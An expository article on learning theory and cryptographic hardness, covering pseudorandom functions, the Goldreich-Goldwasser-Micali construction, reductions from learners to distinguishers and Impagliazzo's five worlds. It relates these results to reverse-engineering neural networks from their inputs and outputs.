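# Recovering a hidden circuit from its inputs and outputs: cryptographic hardness and the reverse-engineering of trained networks

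## A hidden circuit and a list of its inputs and outputs

Computational learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies what algorithms can learn from examples and how much data and computing time they need. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable" gave the field its standard framework. The field's negative results, which show that something is hard to learn, rely heavily on cryptography, because a cipher is secure only if nobody can learn its secret from its visible behaviour. Both fields study the following problem. Someone has a secret circuit, a small arrangement of logic gates, and gives out a long list of inputs with the circuit's output on each. Can anyone else work out the circuit from the list, or at least predict its output on a new input?

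The problem is also relevant to neural networks. Anyone with access to a trained network can record its inputs and outputs, but nobody designed its inner workings. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer such networks disagree about how far the negative results of learning theory apply.

### The game

*The subset parity learning problem* (Vaintrob, 2025) presents the problem as a game between two players. Player A draws a secret circuit C at random. Player B receives pairs (x, C(x)) and must either recover C or predict C(x) for a new x. Vaintrob concludes that, under a hardness assumption, no efficient method gives B reliable information about C beyond some statistical regularities. Commenters on the post disputed the exact form of that assumption.

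A draws the circuit at random because B could trivially win against any one fixed circuit by using an algorithm with that circuit built in. A's method of drawing may be public, as long as the result stays secret.

A Boolean circuit takes n input bits and passes them through gates, with no loops, until a final gate gives the output bit. Each gate computes the AND or OR of two earlier values, or the NOT of one. The circuit's size is its number of gates. For example, four gates can compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The first gate takes the OR of the bits, the second takes their AND, the third negates that AND, and the fourth takes the AND of the first and third gates' outputs. Any program with a bounded running time can be unrolled into a circuit, so circuits are a very general model. Replacing the logic gates with threshold gates, which output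 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set level, gives what Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, call a discrete analogue of a neural network.

The theory classifies quantities by how they grow with n. A quantity is polynomial in n if it stays below n^d for some fixed d, and in this game both the size of C and the number of pairs are polynomial. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and it may make random choices. A probability is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/n^c for every fixed c, as 2^−n does. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. These definitions make clean theorems possible, but they are crude in extreme cases. An algorithm that takes n^50 steps counts as efficient, though it is useless in practice.

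B can get the pairs in two ways. One is from random samples, whose inputs come from a fixed distribution that B does not control. In the simplest case, each input is n fair coin flips. The other is to choose an input x and learn C(x). Learning theorists call such requests membership queries, and Valiant considered them in his 1984 paper.

Recovery means finding a circuit that agrees with C on nearly all inputs. B cannot identify the original arrangement of gates from inputs and outputs alone, since different circuits can compute the same function, and B cannot use random samples to rule out a circuit that differs from C on a single input in 2^100. Exact recovery means finding the original circuit or the secret string that generated it. Weak prediction is much less demanding and requires only that B guess C(x) on a fresh x with probability at least 1/2 + 1/p(n), for some polynomial p. However,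 Goldberg and colleagues cite a result that anyone who could weakly predict all polynomial-size circuits, under every efficient way of drawing the circuit and the inputs, could also predict them almost perfectly.

The form of B's answer matters too. A learner is called proper if it must output a circuit of the same kind as C. An improper learner may output any predictor, such as a neural network or a table with some rules attached. A task can be hard only because the answer must take a particular form. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, separates such hardness results from those showing that certain functions are inherently unpredictable, whatever the form of the predictor. Results about unpredictability need stronger, cryptographic assumptions, and they are the ones that matter for this game. Servedio adds one restriction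 on improper learners, which is that the predictor must run efficiently. Without it, B could simply return the raw samples with an instruction to search through all circuits that fit them, and this would count as a predictor.

### One-way and pseudorandom functions

A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to invert. More exactly, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but given f(x) for a random x, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(x). Multiplication of large primes is the textbook candidate. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography*, multiplying 6,547 by 7,079 to get 46,346,213 takes a little work, but finding the two primes from the product is much harder. Nobody has proved that multiplication, or any other function, is one-way.

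Relying heavily on factoring alone would be unwise. In a joint statement of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards meant to resist quantum computers. The companies withheld the details. SHA-256, a standard function that condenses data into a 256-bit fingerprint, is a quite different kind of candidate. The circuit library *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits* gives a circuit for one step of it with 22,573 AND gates, 110,644 XOR gates and 1,856 NOT gates, about 135,000 in all. Any computer can easily run the step forwards, but there is no known practical way to run it backwards.

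A pseudorandom function is a family of functions f_k, one for each value of a short secret key k. An observer without the key chooses inputs and sees the outputs. These come either from f_k, with k drawn at random, or from a truly random function, whose output on each input is an independent coin flip. The family is pseudorandom if anyone with the key can compute f_k efficiently and no efficient observer without it can tell the two cases apart with more than a negligible advantage.

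The usual practical candidate is AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data under a shared key. Its common version, AES-128, uses a 128-bit key to turn each 128-bit input into a 128-bit output. An older collection from the same library, *(Bristol Format) Circuits of Basic Functions Suitable For MPC and FHE*, gives a circuit for AES with 6,800 AND, 25,124 XOR and 1,692 NOT gates. Even if every XOR is built from four elementary gates, the total is about 109,000, which is small by the standards of modern hardware. To play the game with AES, A draws a key, fixes it inside the circuit, and lets C(x) be the first output bit.

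AES remains unbroken, but researchers have started attacking it with AI models. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find an improved attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson points out that the attack reaches seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 and does not threaten the full cipher. Aumasson finds it perhaps more significant that the model found nothing stronger.

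A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. AES also provides a candidate generator, which uses the key as the seed, encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and joins the outputs in order. Eight encryptions turn 128 random bits into 1,024 bits that look random.

AES and SHA-256 have fixed sizes, so definitions about growing n do not apply to them. Cryptographers trust them because every known attack on the full functions takes far too much computation to carry out. Goldberg and colleagues note that, in the asymptotic theory, if any one of one-way functions, pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions exists, so do the other two.

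### Why the samples contain enough information

B does not lack information. Suppose B has a finite set H of candidate circuits that includes C, and picks any candidate that agrees with all m random samples. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed in 1987 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this candidate errs on at most a fraction ε of fresh inputs, provided that

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

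In the proof, a candidate is bad if it disagrees with C on more than a fraction ε of inputs, weighted by the distribution that supplies the samples. A bad candidate agrees with C on one random sample with probability less than 1 − ε. The samples are independent, so it agrees on all m with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, and the probability that at least one of them fits all the samples is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most |H|·e^(−εm). The condition on m makes this bound at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits the samples is good, and B can pick any of them. C itself always fits, so there is at least one to pick.

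The argument works for any distribution of inputs, as long as B's later tests come from the same distribution. It is a form of Occam's razor. There are few short descriptions, so a wrong one is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. If ℓ bits are enough to write down any candidate, then ln|H| is at most ℓ·ln 2, and the number of samples grows in proportion to the length of the description.

Take circuits with 1,000 gates and 100 inputs. Each gate reads from at most two of the 1,100 available values (100 inputs and 1,000 gate outputs). Eleven bits are enough to name one of these, since 2^11 is 2,048, so the two connections take 22 bits. Two more bits record whether the gate is an AND, an OR or a NOT. That makes 24 bits a gate and 24,000 bits for the circuit, if the last gate is always the output. For 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01, and

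m ≥ (24,000 × 0.693 + 4.6) / 0.01 ≈ 1.7 million.

At 101 bits each, the samples fill about 21 megabytes. They cover a tiny share of the 2^100 possible inputs, yet they almost certainly exclude every circuit of this size that is wrong more than 1% of the time. Cutting the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a billion takes only about 1,600 more samples, but raising the accuracy from 99% to 99.9% takes ten times the data. If inputs are drawn uniformly at random, a circuit that is 99% accurate may still be wrong on about 10^28 of the possible inputs.

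All of this depends on C being small. With no limit on its size, C could be any function of 100 bits, so a description would need 2^100 bits and the bound would require more samples than there are inputs.

For AES, B knows how A draws the circuit and lacks only the 128-bit key, so the same formula gives about 9,300 samples. If AES behaves as randomly as it appears to, B needs far fewer. A wrong key then matches each output bit with probability one half, so after 148 samples there is only about a one-in-a-million chance that any of the 2^128 keys fits other than the right one (or one that acts just like it).

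### What it costs to find a circuit that fits

The bound assumes that B can find a candidate that agrees with the samples, but it doesn't provide a method for finding one. B can always do so by testing every description in turn. Most wrong circuits fail within the first few samples, so each test is quick, and the search takes a long time almost entirely because there are so many descriptions. For 1,000 gates there are 2^24,000, or about 10^7,225. A machine that had checked 10^18 circuits every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36 by now. Many descriptions are of the same circuit with its gates numbered differently, but even without these repeats, the number of circuits would have more than 3,000 digits.

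Trying every AES key is a far smaller job, but still infeasible. At a billion billion keys a second, trying all 2^128 would take about ten trillion years, even though the key fits in 16 bytes and a few hundred samples are enough to determine it.

Servedio concludes that polynomially many examples are enough to learn even the class of all polynomial-size circuits, but that finding a circuit consistent with them may be computationally too hard.

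But a long list of candidates does not by itself make the search hard. Suppose B knows that C is an AND of some of the 100 inputs, some of them possibly negated. There are 3^100 such functions, about 5 × 10^47, which is more than the number of AES keys. Yet B can find one consistent with the samples in a single pass, using an elimination algorithm that Servedio describes. B starts with the AND of all 200 possible terms (each input and its negation). Whenever a sample has output 1, B deletes every term that is false on that sample, since no such term can be part of C. The AND of the remaining terms fits all the data. About 11,400 samples give the 99% guarantee, and the computation takes a couple of million elementary steps, which a laptop can do in a moment.

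Counting candidates therefore cannot distinguish the AND function from AES. The elimination algorithm succeeds because B can use each sample with output 1 to find particular parts of the answer that are wrong, and so correct them one at a time. No one has found a comparable shortcut for AES, and if pseudorandom functions exist, some ways of drawing C allow no such shortcut. But A can deliberately draw a circuit that is hard to learn, whereas a neural network gets its weights from training, which is itself an efficient procedure that works from data. This raises the questions of what B can find in feasible time and whether the answer applies to trained networks.

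## Why fast recovery would break pseudorandom functions

If one-way functions exist, A can draw C so that no efficient learner predicts C's output noticeably better than a coin flip. To prove this, we build a pseudorandom function from a one-way function and let A use it as the hidden circuit. Any efficient algorithm that could learn this function from samples could also be used to tell it apart from a truly random function, which by definition no efficient algorithm can do.

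### The tree construction

*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) starts from a pseudorandom generator G that stretches an n-bit seed s to 2n bits. G₀(s) is the left half of the output and G₁(s) is the right half. Each half is n bits long, so it can be the seed for another round.

The key k is the first seed, and the bits of the input x determine which half to keep in each round. Take the 3-bit input 010. Its first bit is 0, so compute G(k) and keep the left half, G₀(k). The second bit is 1, so feed that half into G and keep the right half of the result, G₁(G₀(k)). The third bit is 0, so go left again:

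f_k(010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(k))).

The function's eight values are the leaves of a binary tree, one for each 3-bit input. The key k is at the root, the two halves of G(k) are at the root's two children, and so on down to the leaves. Each input specifies the path from the root to its leaf.

With 128-bit inputs, the tree has 2^128 leaves, but it doesn't have to be stored, because computing one value takes only 128 rounds. With AES as the generator, each round takes one encryption, either of 0 to get the left half or of 1 to get the right half. At about 109,000 gates per encryption, the whole circuit has about 14 million gates. For a circuit with one output bit, A can use the first bit of the leaf.

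We can show that the leaves look random by replacing the small tree's contents step by step. We first put two independent random strings at the root's children, in place of the two halves of G(k). An observer who noticed the change would have distinguished the output of G from coin flips. The two children now hold truly random seeds, so the same argument lets us put fresh random strings at the four nodes below them, and then at the eight leaves. A function with eight independent random leaves is a truly random function. The whole change takes seven replacements, one for each node that has children. Each replacement shifts the observer's chance of giving a particular verdict by at most α, the largest advantage that any efficient algorithm has against G.

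The large tree has far too many nodes to replace one by one, but an observer who asks for q values follows only q routes, so at most q nodes matter on each of the n levels. Stanford's *The Goldreich-Goldwasser-Micali Construction* therefore bounds the observer's total advantage by α·q·n. Since q and n are polynomial and α is negligible, the product is also negligible.

### Where the generator comes from

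The generator is easiest to build when the one-way function g is also a permutation, meaning that it maps each n-bit string to a different n-bit string. Even if nobody can recover all of s from g(s), some bits of s may be easy to compute from it. The construction therefore needs a bit b(s) that is easy to compute from s but no efficient algorithm can guess from g(s) with more than a negligible advantage over random guessing.

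Goldreich and colleagues sketch Andrew Yao's method for getting one. It applies a one-way permutation to many independent inputs side by side and takes the XOR of selected bits of those inputs. An algorithm that cannot reliably invert the permutation must sometimes get some of the bits wrong, and the XOR of many slightly uncertain bits is close to a coin flip. The side-by-side permutation serves as g.

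The generator outputs b(s), b(g(s)), b(g(g(s))) and so on, until it has twice as many bits as the seed. Suppose someone could guess b(s) better than chance from the bits that come after it. Those later bits can be computed from g(s), so they could also guess b(s) from g(s), which is supposed to be infeasible. The same argument applies to later bits, because g is a permutation and so maps a uniformly random string to another uniformly random string. This means that no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit when the output is read backwards. Yao proved that if a sequence has this property, no efficient test can tell it from coin flips.

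Repeatedly applying a one-way function that is not a permutation may shrink its set of possible outputs, and the function could become easy to invert on that smaller set. The definition in the 1986 paper therefore requires the function to stay hard to invert when applied repeatedly. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later removed this requirement, so any one-way function is enough.

### From a learner to a distinguisher

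Valiant (1984) linked cryptography to learning in *A Theory of the Learnable*, slightly before the journal version of the tree construction appeared. He considered a cipher for which an attacker who picks messages and sees their encryptions cannot work out an algorithm for the encryption function, or even for an approximation to it. Valiant pointed out that this means the function is not learnable. He called this "circumstantial evidence", since it depends on good ciphers existing. Rivest, in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, later matched the terms of the two fields. The secret key in cryptography corresponds to the target function in learning theory, and kinds of attack correspond to ways of getting data.

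The tree construction turns the observation into a theorem. Suppose a learner L for the family f_k takes m random samples and returns a predictor h, which gives the right label on a fresh random input with probability 1/2 + γ. This probability is an average over the random key, the samples and any random choices L makes. We use L to build a distinguisher D, which is given access to an oracle F that is either f_k for a random key or a truly random function, and must determine which. D works as follows.

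1. D draws m random inputs, asks the oracle for F on each of them, and gives the pairs to L.
2. L returns its predictor h.
3. D draws one more random input x, computes h(x), and asks the oracle for F(x).
4. D outputs "keyed" if the two bits match and "random" if they differ.

If F is a keyed function, the samples are of the kind L can handle, so h(x) matches F(x) with probability 1/2 + γ. If F is truly random and x is not one of the m inputs L has already seen, F(x) is a coin flip independent of the samples, so h(x) matches it with probability 1/2 whatever L does. The probability that x is one of those inputs is at most m/2^n, which is about 10^−24 for the 1.7 million samples and 100-bit inputs of the earlier example.

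D's advantage is therefore at least γ − m/2^n. D does little beyond running L and h, so if they are efficient, D is too. No efficient distinguisher has more than a negligible advantage against a pseudorandom function, so γ must be negligible, and L cannot achieve even weak prediction.

The argument is constructive because each step turns one algorithm into another. A learner for all polynomial-size circuits would give a distinguisher for the tree, then one for the generator, and eventually an algorithm that inverts the one-way function. This would work for every one-way function, including multiplication of large primes if that is one-way.

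### What an edge of one percentage point is worth

Suppose L is right 51% of the time, so γ is 0.01. D then outputs "keyed" 51% of the time for a keyed function and 50% of the time for a random one. A single run of D is weak evidence, but if the gap stays at 0.01 as n grows, the keyed functions don't meet the definition of pseudorandom.

To reach a firm verdict, D can keep the same h and repeat steps 3 and 4 on N fresh inputs, counting the matches. Assume that h is right on 51% of inputs when the function is keyed. D sets a threshold halfway, at 50.5%, and errs only if the observed share of matches strays from its expected value by at least half a percentage point in the wrong direction. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this risk. If N independent results are each 0 or 1, their average strays from its expected value by t or more in a given direction with probability at most e^(−2Nt²). For t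 = 0.005 the bound is e^(−N/20,000), and it falls to 1% when

N = 20,000 × ln 100 ≈ 92,000.

So about 92,000 fresh tests are enough to separate 51% from 50% with at most a 1% chance of error in either case, which adds little to the 1.7 million samples in the earlier example.

For a general edge γ and error probability δ, the same calculation gives N = 2·ln(1/δ)/γ². If p is a polynomial, an edge of 1/p(n) takes about a constant times p(n)² tests to detect. That number is still polynomial, which is why such an edge counts as a success in the theory. An edge of 2^−64 would take about 3 × 10^39 tests.

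### Which learners and keys the proof covers

D uses L only by giving it data and uses h only by evaluating it, so L may be gradient descent on a neural network, a search over decision trees, or a method that nobody has invented yet. The design of L may also use everything about the family f_k except the key. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, state the result in this generality: if a one-way function exists, then for some polynomial p(n), no polynomial-time algorithm learns the circuits with n inputs and at most p(n) gates, whatever polynomial-time predictors it outputs.

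Hardness results that do depend on the form of the answer can be fragile. Suppose C is an OR of two ANDs, such as (a AND b) OR (c AND d). Rivest cites a proof by Pitt and Valiant that finding a formula of this shape to fit the samples is NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for it would solve a huge range of problems that most researchers believe to be intractable. But the same function can also be written as

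(a OR c) AND (a OR d) AND (b OR c) AND (b OR d).

A learner allowed to answer in this form can reuse the elimination algorithm for ANDs, treating each OR of at most two terms as a single candidate. With 100 inputs there are only about 20,000 candidates, so learning is no longer hard. Changing the form of the answer can't help with f_k, because D works with any h it can run.

The proof also holds if B chooses the inputs. The definition of a pseudorandom function already lets the observer choose inputs, so whenever L requests the label of a particular input, D queries the oracle on that input and returns the answer to L. The calculation is the same, except that m now also counts these requests.

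Goldreich and colleagues proved a stronger result. In their version, the learner queries the function on inputs of its choice, then picks a new input. It receives two strings in random order, the function's value on that input and a random string, and must identify the function's value. No efficient learner can do this more than negligibly better than guessing. Goldreich and colleagues compare the situation to physics. If one-way functions exist, then simple laws, freely chosen experiments and a tolerance for approximate answers are not enough, in general, to make prediction tractable. Their paper opens with an older challenge from Alan Turing, who had set up a small program on a Manchester computer that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another, and who defied anyone to predict its output for untried numbers.

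The hardness also holds for a key drawn at random. An NP-complete problem, by comparison, has some hard instances but may be easy on nearly all the instances that come up. Suppose L reaches 51% on one key in a hundred and fails on the rest. D can lower its false-alarm rate to one in a thousand by running about 138,000 tests. It then outputs "keyed" for at least 0.99% of keys but for at most 0.1% of truly random functions, so it still has an advantage of about 0.9 percentage points. The same method works for any non-negligible share of keys. The theorem therefore rules out even what Goldberg and colleagues call heuristic learnability, a lenient standard under which a learner may fail on exceptional circuits and inputs as long as it does well on average.

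### Exact recovery as function inversion

So far B has only tried to predict. Finding the key itself is a different task, and it has a direct description in terms of one-way functions. Consider the map that takes a key and a list of inputs, and returns the inputs with their labels:

Φ(k, x₁, …, x_m) = (x₁, …, x_m, f_k(x₁), …, f_k(x_m)).

Φ is easy to compute. When A draws a random key and gives B random samples, B has the value of Φ at a random point. Inverting Φ means finding a key that produces the same labels. With enough samples, this recovers A's key, up to keys that give the same function. So exact recovery from random samples is infeasible if and only if Φ is hard to invert.

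If f_k is pseudorandom, Φ is hard to invert once there are somewhat more samples than key bits. Otherwise D could distinguish f_k from a random function without predicting any outputs. With a 128-bit key, D would collect 148 samples from the oracle, run the inverter, and check whether the resulting key fits. For a keyed function, a fitting key always exists, and the inverter finds one at its usual success rate. For a truly random function, the chance that any key fits is about one in a million, by the same count as for wrong AES keys. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, use the same search for a consistent key to show that pseudorandom functions could not exist if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve.

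The key can be hard to find even when the labels are easy to predict. Let g be a one-way function with 128 output bits, and let f_k(x) be the bit of g(k) selected by the first seven bits of x. Finding a key that fits requires inverting g. But a thousand random samples will usually reveal all 128 bits of g(k), and B can then predict every label from a short table without finding k. A proof that nobody can recover the key is therefore much weaker than a proof that nobody can predict the labels.

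### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the class of all circuits up to some polynomial size, and smaller classes can still be easy to learn, as the ANDs are. Bogdanov and Rosen also use the reduction in the other direction, to show that a class with an efficient learner cannot contain a pseudorandom function. For example, linear threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of the input bits with a fixed level, have an efficient learner, so no family of them can look random, even to an observer who sees only random samples.

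The theorem also does not show that any particular circuit is hard to learn, since a learner could have that circuit built in. The hardness depends on how the circuit is drawn, so anyone who wants to apply the theorem to circuits from another source would have to show that this source is also hard to predict.

The theorem gives no guarantee at a fixed size. The polynomial p(n) may be large, and the proof doesn't settle whether circuits with 1,000 gates and 100 inputs are hard to learn. It does show how to turn a learner into an attack on the generator, and how strong that attack would be. If a learner reaches 51% accuracy on the 14-million-gate tree built from AES after a million samples, D has an advantage of about 0.01 against the tree. Dividing by q·n, which is 128 million, leaves an advantage of about 8 × 10^−11 against the generator. Someone guessing AES keys at random would need more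 than 10^28 guesses to match it.

In practice, designers rarely use the tree. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that the most efficient pseudorandom functions are direct designs such as AES. DES, a 1970s cipher with a 56-bit key, is another direct design, and Mitsuru Matsui found a way to learn it from 2^43 (about nine trillion) input-output pairs. Bogdanov and Rosen still consider DES remarkably secure apart from its short key. A machine testing a billion billion keys a second would find the key in less than a tenth of a second.

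## Which assumption the hardness needs, and how well it stands

The proof that B cannot predict C assumed a one-way function. Vaintrob's post *The subset parity learning problem* derived B's failure from a weaker assumption of the P-versus-NP kind, P ≠ BPP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve without random choices, and BPP is the corresponding class for algorithms that may make random choices. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check.

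Commenters objected to the formula P ≠ BPP and to the claim Vaintrob meant it to express. The formula would mean that random choices give algorithms extra power, which most theorists doubt. Vaintrob had meant that some problems in NP have no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one. But one commenter, frisby, doubted that this assumption would be enough, and was "pretty sure" that the hardness of learning circuits from random samples is known only if one-way functions exist. Vaintrob had already noted in a footnote that some cryptographic assumption might be needed, and agreed in the replies that with random inputs the problem is probably closer to one-way functions than to P versus NP.

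If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved the converse.

### Why P ≠ NP may not be enough

3-SAT is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of three variables, each possibly negated. The task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some formulas, but those formulas could be rare, and there might be no efficient way to generate them.

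A one-way function requires much more than worst-case hardness. Nearly all instances must be hard, and it must be possible to generate them quickly along with their solutions, by choosing x and computing f(x). Consider the function that takes a 3-SAT formula φ and an assignment a of values to its variables, and returns φ and a bit that records whether a satisfies φ. Anyone who could invert this function on every output could solve 3-SAT, so if P ≠ NP it is hard to invert in the worst case. But it is useless for cryptography. A random assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 1,000 random clauses with probability (7/8)^1000, or about 10^−58. The output bit is therefore almost always "false", and anyone can invert the function by picking another random assignment, which will almost certainly give the same output.

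A cleverer function might avoid this problem, but some theorems show why that is hard to prove. The obvious way to prove it would be a reduction that solves any 3-SAT formula by calling a supposed inverter for f. *One-way Functions and Partial MCSP* (Allender, Cheraghchi and colleagues, 2021) reviews results that rule out black-box reductions of this kind if they fix all their calls in advance, unless some widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong. Reductions whose later calls depend on earlier answers might still work. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao (2008) found a similar barrier for learning. They showed that if one of the usual kinds of reduction could base the hardness of learning on NP-hardness, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes built on top of NP, and most theorists expect it to have infinitely many distinct levels.

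### Fitting a small circuit to a fixed list

An assumption like P ≠ NP does make a related task hard. Suppose B gets an arbitrary list of inputs and labels, not necessarily random samples, and has to find a circuit of at most s gates that fits all of them. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is NP-hard under randomized reductions, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP. In the discussion under Vaintrob's post, frisby pointed to a result of this form.

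Vaintrob had sketched why such a result is plausible if the circuits have a special form. In the sketch, each circuit contains a secret assignment a and, on input i, outputs whether a satisfies clause i of a formula φ. Some circuit of this form fits a list of all "true" labels exactly when φ has a satisfying assignment, so finding the circuit solves 3-SAT. Hirahara's theorem limits the size of the circuits but doesn't require them to have a special form.

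The size limit is needed because without it B could use a lookup table. Testing whether a 100-bit input equals a given string takes about 100 gates, so a circuit of at most about 170 million gates can store the 1.7 million samples from the earlier example. That circuit fits the samples perfectly but doesn't help predict the outputs for new inputs.

Hirahara's theorem doesn't settle whether the game with random samples is hard, for two reasons. The reduction produces carefully built lists, while the lists produced by A's circuit and random inputs may nearly always be easy to fit. B can also answer with a circuit several times larger than C, or with any other efficient predictor, and finding one of these could be easy even though finding a circuit within a strict size limit is NP-hard.

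### A lower bound that counts samples

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) uses NP-hardness to derive a lower bound for learning that holds whatever form the predictor takes. It does this by limiting the learner's number of samples as well as its running time.

For each formula φ with n variables, the hidden function stores the first satisfying assignment of φ, written in an error-correcting code so that most of the encoding's bits are enough to work out the rest. On the input (φ, i) it returns bit i of the encoding, and on any input that doesn't begin with φ it returns 0. A single sample that begins with φ reveals the formula, and a learner with unlimited time could then find the assignment by trying them all. With a number of samples proportional to n, a learner can read most of the encoding off the labels.

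Suppose that an efficient learner needed only s samples. To solve φ, we could write down s inputs of the form (φ, i) and try all 2^s ways of labelling them. For each labelling, we run the learner, decode its predictor into an assignment, and check whether the assignment satisfies φ. One of the labellings is correct, so if φ has a solution, we will probably find one. If s is at most a constant times log n, there are only polynomially many labellings, and the procedure is efficient. So if RP ≠ NP, a version of P ≠ NP that allows for random choices, no efficient learner can work with so few samples.

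This doesn't support the original claim in Vaintrob's post, because B has polynomially many samples, and with that many these functions are easy to learn. A would also struggle to build one of them from a hard formula, because A would first have to solve the formula.

Blanc and colleagues also give a sharper version, in which a learner needs exponential time even with some fixed fraction of n samples. This version assumes a randomized form of the exponential time hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof, found by one of its models, that the hypothesis is false. That proof would leave the sharper version without a basis, but it does not affect the bound from RP ≠ NP.

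### Without one-way functions, B can predict

Impagliazzo and Levin in 1990, and Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton in 1993, proved a converse to the hardness theorem. If there are no one-way functions, then for every efficient public method of drawing the circuit and the inputs, some efficient algorithm B achieves weak prediction from random samples alone. Goldberg and colleagues outline the proof, which turns a distinguisher into a next-bit predictor and uses that predictor as a learner.

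Suppose that A's method turns a random string r into a circuit C, and that each input is n coin flips. Define a generator G whose seed consists of r and m inputs, and whose output is the labelled list

x₁, C(x₁), x₂, C(x₂), …, x_m, C(x_m).

Each label adds one bit, so the output is longer than the seed whenever m is greater than the length of r. If r has 128 bits, n is 100 and m is 256, then G stretches 25,728 bits to 25,856.

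Without one-way functions there are no pseudorandom generators, so some efficient test T distinguishes G's output from random bits. The probability that T outputs "real" is higher by ε on a list with true labels than on a list with random ones, where ε is at least one over a polynomial.

T classifies whole lists, but B must predict a single label. The proof therefore uses lists in which the first i labels are true and the rest are coin flips. As i goes from 0 to m, the probability that T outputs "real" rises by ε in total, or by ε/m per step on average. Each step changes only one label, from a coin flip to the true value. B can therefore predict the label of a fresh input x as follows.

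1. B picks i at random from 1 to m and takes i − 1 random samples.
2. B puts x in position i and gives it a coin flip b as its label.
3. B fills the remaining positions with random inputs and coin-flip labels, and runs T on the list.
4. If T answers "real", B predicts b. Otherwise B predicts the opposite.

Let p be the probability that T answers "real" when b is the right label, and q the probability when b is wrong. B is then correct with probability

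½·p + ½·(1 − q) = ½ + (p − q)/2.

T outputs "real" with probability p when position i has the true label, and with probability (p + q)/2 when it has a random label. The difference is again (p − q)/2, so B's edge at position i equals this difference, which is ε/m on average.

If ε is 0.1 and m is 256, B is right about 50.04% of the time, which still counts as weak prediction. The argument also works for every efficient way of drawing the circuit, so B can be strengthened to predict almost perfectly, by a result on weak predictors that Goldberg and colleagues cite.

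The full theorem must also exclude functions that are one-way at infinitely many input lengths but not at every length. If the inputs are not uniformly random bits, T must distinguish true labels from random labels on the same inputs. A more general theorem about one-way functions guarantees that such a T exists.

So, apart from the refinement about input lengths, A has an efficient way of drawing circuits that defeats every efficient B if and only if one-way functions exist.

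### What "a random circuit" has to mean

In the hardness theorem, A draws only a key at random. Drawing the gates and wires at random instead does not make prediction hard. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, and each gate reads two values chosen uniformly from the inputs and the earlier gates (a NOT gate reads one). The chance that the last gate reads only inputs is at least (100/1,099)², or about 0.8%. In that case C depends on at most two input bits, and B can find it by testing every such function against the samples. If none fits, B guesses. With this strategy, B is right at least 50.4% of the time on average. B's advantage over guessing shrinks only polynomially as circuits grow, so B always achieves weak prediction.

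The converse theorem has a restriction too. Its proof covers only efficient methods of drawing, because G has to run A's method. The proof also gives B a different predictor for each method, and each predictor may fail on some circuits, so the theorem would guarantee nothing if an opponent could pick the worst circuit for B.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo named and described five possible worlds consistent with what was known about computational complexity. Nobody has yet proved which one we live in. The two theorems show the outcome of the game in each world.

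| World | What is true there | Can B weakly predict every circuit that A draws efficiently? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | Yes, and B can also find the smallest circuit that fits |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but every NP problem is easy on nearly all instances | Yes |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on typical instances, but there are no one-way functions | Yes |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | No |
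| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | No |

P ≠ NP excludes only Algorithmica. It leaves open Pessiland, where A can easily produce problems that nobody can solve, but can't set B a hard problem to which A knows the solution.

Allender and colleagues suggest a way to exclude Pessiland. They study the problem of fitting a small circuit to a list and consider algorithms that may fail to answer but never answer wrongly. They show that one-way functions exist if every efficient algorithm of this kind fails to answer on at least a polynomial fraction of lists. To exclude Pessiland, it would then be enough to prove that the list problem is hard on average whenever any problem in NP is, but nobody has proved this.

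### The assumptions in December 2026

AI models have recently settled several old questions about computational hardness. Such a result would rule out all one-way functions if it showed that time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is easy to compute on average. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a given number of steps. Liu and Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if this length is hard to compute on average, as Allender and colleagues recount.

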